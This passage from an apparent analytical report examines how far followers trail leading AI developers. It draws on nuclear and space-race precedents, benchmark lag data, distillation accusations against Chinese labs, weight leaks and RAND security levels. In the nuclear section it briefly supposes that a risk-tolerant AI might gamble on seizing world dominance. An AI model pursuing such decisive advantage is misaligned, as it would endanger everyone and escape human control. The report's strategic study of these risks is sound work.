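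They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a small fault in one can ruin the whole aircraft. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they give the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which is too unreliable for a plane with only one engine. A spy can steal the drawings, but much of the skill needed to make the engine reliable is tacit. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

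A critic replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty is not enough to stop it. Export controls and patents may also be holding China back, in which case complexity explains less of its lag. The argument from complexity is strongest for a follower that wants to equal the leader's best equipment. A state that only wants to deter an attack can manage with a cruder weapon, and the first Soviet bomb was enough for that.

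### How long the leaders stayed alone

Bostrom based his range of a few months to a few years partly on nuclear bombs and spaceflight. The dates of the first successes broadly fit that range, at least for the gap between first and second place.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third | Lag behind the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Britain, October 1952 | 7 years |
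| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 | about 5 years |
| Satellite on its own rocket | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France, November 1965 | 8 years |
| Person in space on its own rocket | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks | China, October 2003 | 42 years |

Some of the short lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and no American did until February 1962, ten months after the Soviet flight. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 had a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviets did not test a comparable weapon until 1955. With these corrections, the second country was between four months and four years behind.

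In each case the two superpowers were racing each other, and every other country came much later. The order among the later countries could also change. France tested an atomic bomb four years before China, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year before France.

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. In KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more weapons. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. American supplies were also small at first. Dennis notes that a second uranium bomb would not have been ready until January 1946. The early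 monopoly was therefore probably not a decisive strategic advantage, though it might have become one if it had lasted long enough.

A third participant in the reading group observed that a government would hardly accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of ruling the world. An AI that cared less about risk might accept those odds. So American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence about what another actor in the lead would do, especially one with a weapon that could disarm its rival at little risk to itself.

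The bomb has spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. A tenth country, South Africa, built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. The basic physics has been public for decades, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why there are so few. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most important barrier, but many rich countries with nuclear reactors could have overcome it and chose not to, partly because of alliances and arms agreements.

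### How far the parallel with AI goes

A stolen bomb design leaves the thief with a factory to build, whereas stolen model weights are already the finished product. A follower can copy them exactly, at almost no cost, and run them without knowing how their makers trained them. One of Grace's readers remarked that leaving a joint nuclear project means building reactors, while starting a rival AI project might only require stealing some thumb drives. (Theft from AI companies has its own record, which differs from that of the Manhattan Project.)

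The thief would still need compute, which might limit the spread of self-improving AI as fissile material limited the spread of the bomb. Both are expensive, and both depend on large plants that are hard to hide. Making advanced chips also takes the kind of tacit skill that Gilli and Gilli found in jet engines. But governments controlled fissile material from the beginning, while companies have sold AI chips commercially around the world. A serious follower probably owns many chips already, and they can be reused, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. A chip shortage would therefore hold back newcomers more than an established rival.

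How much spies could help a rival depends on where the leader's advantage comes from. According to the essay on nuclear espionage, if AI improves mainly through larger models and more compute, no single stolen idea is likely to matter as much as the implosion design did. If progress depends on one unexpected insight, a spy could pass it on in a few pages. Some of the leader's advantage may also lie in its researchers' sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which is hard to acquire without hiring them. A stolen self-improving AI could make up for some of that because, unlike the papers Fuchs gave the Soviets, it could answer engineers' questions about how to use it.

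The two technologies differ most in what the leader gains from being first. An atomic bomb does not design better bombs, so having one did not by itself extend the American lead. An AI developer 49 months behind the leader would start after Gan's 18-month takeoff had ended. The Soviet Union could still deter an attack despite getting the bomb four years late, because even a few bombs can destroy cities. A second self-improving AI would give its owner similar protection only if the leader's more capable system could not disable it first.

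## How far behind the leading AI laboratories their followers are

The longest lead any AI developer has held since early 2023 lasted about a year, far less than the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. The leading American companies now follow one another within weeks or months, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have usually been two to nine months behind.

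Researchers measure the lag by giving different developers' models the same tests, then finding when the leader's best model did about as well as the follower's does now. Their choice of tests, and of how close two scores must be to count as equal, can more than double the measured lag.

### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, for 98 days.

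However, a new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, and o1 replaced it in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in March 2025, but OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later with o3 and extended it with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Judging by the scores in Epoch's data, no other company passed OpenAI again until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI therefore led for all but about three weeks of those fourteen months, a much more stable lead than the seven-week median suggests.

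The leads were also small. Epoch counts any higher score as a change at the top, even when the difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days later with 161.0, effectively a tie. Other American companies were further back. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was about level with an OpenAI model released four months earlier, and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old. In the first half of 2026, the leader had one or two rivals within weeks of it and several more within about half a year.

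### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so these models provide the most detailed evidence about followers. Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured how far the best open-weight model lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, counting back to the last date on which no model had been significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

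Four months is near the low end of what Epoch's data support. Edwards and Emberson used a lenient test for catching up. Epoch re-estimated every score many times from resampled data, and an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The open models were also eight points behind on average, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months.

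*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

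AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

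CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which were not public, and combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

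CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. On its ability scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. The two performed almost equally well in mathematics, but V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult hacking problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

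DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI has an interest in showing that American models are ahead, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article also points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and Epoch's index supports its result for this model. V4 Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, which also puts V4 Pro about eight and a half months behind.

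Much of the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight therefore comes from which follower is chosen and how close its score must be to count as caught up. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 151.4, higher than the best American model of October 2025.

### Why some tests make followers look closer

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, sometimes using the test questions themselves. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private benchmarks can overestimate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original.

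In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the top model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so private questions may not explain the whole change. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine benchmarks, so a follower can be far behind overall and lead in a particular skill.

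A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release, so release-day figures are lower than an average over time like Epoch's. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked how far behind open-weight models are on release day, and mostly finds two to six months. On its release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

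A short lag on release day can also follow a much longer wait for an open model to match an earlier closed one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind by Raschka's method when it came out in July 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, treats it as the first open model to replicate GPT-4's capability, more than a year after GPT-4. An open model that matches one closed model may also still trail the best one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scores 51 points, level with a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already scores 60.

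| Measured by | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadTopics (Raschka's figures) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, on release day | 2 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January to May 2026 | General index, daily average | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |

Later results on hacking are towards the upper end of the range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility that export controls and a crackdown on distillation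 will leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. For the difficult, practical work that AI research requires, six to nine months is probably a better estimate of the Chinese lag than two to four.

Both ranges are short compared with the lags for other inventions, since a typical lag of six months corresponds to a rediscovery rate of 75% a year.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

Average lags do not show how a follower catches up. In one well-documented case, the leader found a new way to train models and kept most of the details secret.

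OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Unlike earlier models, it wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. In the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not explain how the rewards worked or which problems it had used. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

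The Chinese company DeepSeek had to guess the rest. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two ideas that did not work well. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other used a tree search like those in programs that play Go. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It took a language model it already had, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded attempts that reached the right answer and followed the right format. The model's score on a set of difficult competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then used a few thousand worked examples and further training to produce R1, a more capable model whose output was easier to read.

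DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On the same day another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method for its model Kimi k1.5. Neither company's method used the tree search or the step-by-step grader. The two followers apparently needed little more than the knowledge that reinforcement learning worked, a rough description of the result and access to the product.

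By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 was about as good as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition problems to o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions to o1's 75.7%. Other evidence is less favorable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it "did not actually catch up". On Epoch's index, the revised R1 of May 2025 is about level with o1. Counting from o1's release, DeepSeek was therefore about five weeks behind by its own figures and perhaps as much as five months behind by Epoch's.

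Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think later open models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. For a laboratory that wants to automate research, when a copy becomes useful matters more than when it matches the original on a test.

### How others re-created AlphaEvolve

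A second case is closer to self-improvement. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs. A model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The system stores the good versions and gives some of them to the model as examples for the next round of changes. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so Gemini had slightly sped up the training of later Gemini models.

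Google published a white paper that explained the loop and showed which parts contributed most, but did not release the code. Anyone copying the system had to work out how to choose the examples, word the requests and keep the search from settling too early on one kind of solution. Within about a week, the software engineer Asankhaya Sharma released an open version called OpenEvolve.

Sharma tested OpenEvolve on a puzzle from Google's paper, which asks for 26 circles inside a square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known result from 2.634 to 2.635. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, which is 99.96% of AlphaEvolve's result but no better than the previous record. In September, the Japanese company Sakana AI released another open version, ShinkaEvolve, which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying only about 150 programs.

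Copying was this quick because the copiers could rent the hardest part of the system, the language model. OpenEvolve used Google's own Gemini models. But neither copy could reproduce the effect on Gemini's training, because that required Google's training code and data centres. A follower can write a self-improvement loop in a week, but it won't gain much without a leading model and large training runs of its own to speed up.

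### Why following gets cheaper

Even after OpenAI published its method for GPT-3 in May 2020, other developers found the model hard to replicate. No open-weight model of the same size and similar quality appeared until Meta's OPT-175B two years later. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for Rethink Priorities, identified compute and skilled engineers as the main obstacles. Well-equipped followers were faster. DeepMind had trained a comparable model, Gopher, by December 2020 but did not reveal it until a year later, so public releases made DeepMind seem much further behind than it was.

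Catching up has become easier partly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Researchers find better designs, training methods and data, and a follower can use all the improvements made after the leader trained its model. Estimates of the pace differ enormously. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) that it falls much faster for capabilities that somebody has already reached.

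How long a follower with less compute stays behind depends on how fast the compute needed to match a given model falls. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year. If the follower's compute does not grow, it can match the leader's current model after ln 10 / ln *r* years. That is about 25 months if *r* is 3, but less than 7 months if *r* is 60.

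Individual pairs of models give very different rates of decline in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the training compute, or roughly a fifteenfold fall per year. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the compute, but that gap probably mainly reflects how inefficiently xAI had used its chips. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so neither calculation can settle the dispute.

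Some of the saving also comes from drawing on the leader's work rather than from better methods. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

The price of one training run is also a poor guide to the cost of catching up. DeepSeek later said that the chips used for R1's extra training would have cost about $294,000 to rent, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the model it was built on. Neither figure includes failed experiments, staff or buying the chips. A new company with $6 million could not have done the same, because a follower still needs a strong model to start from, enough compute to try many ideas, and people who can tell which ideas are worth trying.

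### Whether the lag would last

Other industries provide a rough comparison. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), economist Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American manufacturing firms, found that rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The information spread through staff changing jobs, suppliers, customers and conversations among engineers. AI followers have often matched a leader's model in less time than those rivals took to learn how a product worked.

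Copying something takes more than knowing how it works. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), a study of 48 new products by Mansfield and two colleagues, found that imitation took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. AI companies can follow faster than this because they are already working on similar models when the leader releases one. Much of what looks like copying is therefore parallel work that finishes a little later.

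The measured lags might not hold for a self-improving AI. Nearly all of them compare released models, and a leader may have a much better one in-house. Followers also learn from what the leader sells. DeepSeek could see from o1-preview that the approach worked, and Sharma could pay to use Gemini. A leader that kept its best model for its own research would give followers much less to work with. A sudden jump in capability could also change the lags. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large gains in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

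The leader's acceleration could also lengthen the lag. Suppose a follower is eight points behind on Epoch's index and both sides gain 14 points a year, so the lag is about seven months. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year, close to the 1.9-fold increase that METR estimated at Anthropic, while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year the follower is 22 points behind, a lag of more than nine months. To keep the lag at seven months, the follower would have to speed up as much as the leader did, seven months later. A rival that already automates much of its own research might manage that, but one that depends mainly on the leader's published papers and products probably would not, particularly if the leader stopped releasing them.

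## Copying, leaks and theft in AI

A follower that cannot match the leader's research may still take its results. It can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), hire people who know the leader's methods, or obtain the leader's model weights. Distillation is the best documented, because American companies and agencies published detailed accusations about it throughout 2026. Stolen weights would give a follower the most, but very few cases are known.

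### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Distillation adjusts a weaker model, the student, so that it gives higher probabilities to what a stronger model, the teacher, has written. If the teacher answered a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training lowers the quantity

−[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

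where *q* is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, the quantity is about 69 if the student gives each token a probability of 50%, and about 10.5 if it gives each one 90%. After training on enough answers, the student also does better on similar questions that nobody put to the teacher.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, according to Anthropic's statements in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, because they also teach the student how to reach an answer. A teacher can help with reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a computer could check, but many useful tasks can't be checked this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using Claude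 to grade answers and produce tens of thousands of new tasks.

The student learns only from the teacher's answers that its developer has collected. The developer does not get the teacher's weights, training data or methods. It also learns little about skills it never asked the teacher to use. If the leader keeps a model in-house, other developers have no answers to collect.

A follower that relies on distillation will lag behind the leader because it can't collect a model's answers until the leader gives outsiders access. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, and the follower then needs one month to collect answers and three to train and test its own model. The follower will be at least six months behind, however skilled its engineers are.

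### The accusations of 2026

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

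The three had concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. An AI needs the same skills to do AI research. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other American companies reported similar activity. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers, and Google had documented attempts against Gemini.

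In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter to two senators, it attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's figures from September were higher still (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The daily averages below are each total divided by the length of its period.

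| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
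| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. An exchange is also a poor unit of measurement, because it can be one short reply or a long piece of programming.

The US government took up the complaint in April. In a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese actors of extracting capabilities from American models. On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

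The advisory, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, calls distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy. It accuses Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its most capable class of models, so the company's strictest safeguards had not kept distillers out.

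The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the advisory offers no direct evidence even for awareness.

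China rejects the accusations. According to PC Gamer, its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander". After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the Ministry of Commerce called them "groundless and legally unsound". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

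Most of this evidence consists of the American companies' account records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting distillation, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. But three competing companies reported the same kind of activity, and Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe people in China training models on answers from American ones. It is therefore hard to doubt that distillation of American models is widespread in China, but it is much less clear how much the leading Chinese models gained from it.

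### How much the followers owe to distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither gave a measurement. Even Just Security, which supports sanctions against the companies, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign adds to a model.

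The number of exchanges does not track the quality of the models. In the February figures, DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for about four-fifths, yet DeepSeek's were the models that had alarmed American competitors. Even at 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, the model underlying R1.

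That comparison understates the contribution, though, because developers use far less data in the later stages of training, where distilled answers are most useful. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that. In a paper that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. DeepSeek may also have taken much more from other companies than from Anthropic.

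According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes a campaign that fed the training of R1 and V3, and lists the models DeepSeek targeted. But Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so they can only have helped with later versions. Only some of the GPT-4 models on the list were available early enough to help with the original. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI, which makes some contribution to R1 plausible but doesn't show that R1 would have failed without that data.

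*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, gives a further reason for doubt. The researchers trained open models of several sizes on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed at first, but tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They had closed little of the gap on tasks that the collected answers did not cover well, and starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding answers. These results suggest that distillation works best for followers that are already close to the leader. However, the experiments used small models and predate the reasoning data that distillers now want most, so they don't show how much a well-equipped laboratory can gain.

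Better evidence may come from what happens when distillers can collect less data. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is the company's own measurement. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, Alibaba's 151 million would drop to between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February, so a determined follower might still get a useful amount. It could also turn to another company's model, so the protection depends on the least protected leading developer.

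A month later there were signs of an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them blamed the safeguards in part. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes developers under pressure from both the safeguards and the limits on computing power. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an older and smaller model, and claimed that a new design made it as good as models about three or four times its size.

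These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the chip restrictions make it hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards. Still, a delay of weeks or a few months would fit the view that distillation shortens the followers' lag but isn't the only thing that keeps them competitive.

### The official response to distillation

American law is poorly suited to dealing with distillation. Export controls cover chips and some software, but Kevin Wolf, who formerly ran the Commerce Department's export administration, said that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a model. A bill before Congress would extend the controls to some remote access.

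In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to a company. By mid-October the government had put nobody on the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In the September advisory, it instead asked AI companies to share information and to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Honest customers who use a model heavily could also get worse answers, with no way of knowing.

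A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It may matter more than any measure against distillation, since a developer needs compute to train on another model's answers, however it got them. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

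### Leaks and departing staff

In the best-known leak of model weights, which involved no break-in, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on the internet forum 4chan. LLaMA was a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights each. Meta had announced it about a week earlier, in February 2023, and offered it only to researchers whose applications it approved. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on laptops, and Meta could not recall the copies.

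The episode also showed how developers can combine leaked weights with distillation. In March 2023, a Stanford team with legitimate access to LLaMA fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make, not counting what Meta had spent on LLaMA. Anybody who had downloaded the leaked weights could have done much the same.

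LLaMA was not the leading model of its day, however. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 a few weeks later, and Meta released LLaMA's successor for free that July. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models, as Mistral confirmed. Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders before the leaks, which a developer guarding a self-improving AI would be unlikely to do.

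An insider can also take methods. Axios mentions the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets. Ding had copied files about the chips and software Google uses to train large models in its data centres, while secretly working with two companies in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

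The files described the machinery for building a model but did not include a finished one, so a follower could use them only after making or buying comparable machinery. The verdict does not show that the theft sped up a Chinese project, because a court can convict someone of stealing trade secrets without proof that anybody profited from them. The case is better evidence of how long theft can go undetected. Ding began copying files in 2022, and Google found out only near the end of 2023.

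Far more knowledge probably moves when people change jobs legally. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first Claude model came out in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can sue over stolen documents, but it cannot stop a researcher from remembering which experiments failed. Such knowledge is often tacit, and the builders of the atomic bomb found it hard to pass on in writing.

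Meta later tried to buy such knowledge. After Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, the company recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, reportedly offering some of them packages worth $100 million or more. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was about four months behind OpenAI when it came out in April 2026. Hiring was not the only cause, because Meta already had enormous amounts of compute and experienced staff. But the case suggests that a rich company that has fallen behind can come within a few months of the leader again in about a year.

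Hiring a leader's researchers works less well across borders, and it is slow compared with a short takeoff. A researcher who changes jobs may need several months to teach a new team and make a difference. By then, a leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion might be using newer methods, and fewer of its ideas would come from human researchers, so rivals could learn less by hiring them.

### Theft of model weights

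*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five levels of security for an AI developer. Each level should withstand a more capable kind of attacker than the last, and the report roughly describes the resources each kind would have.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
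| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

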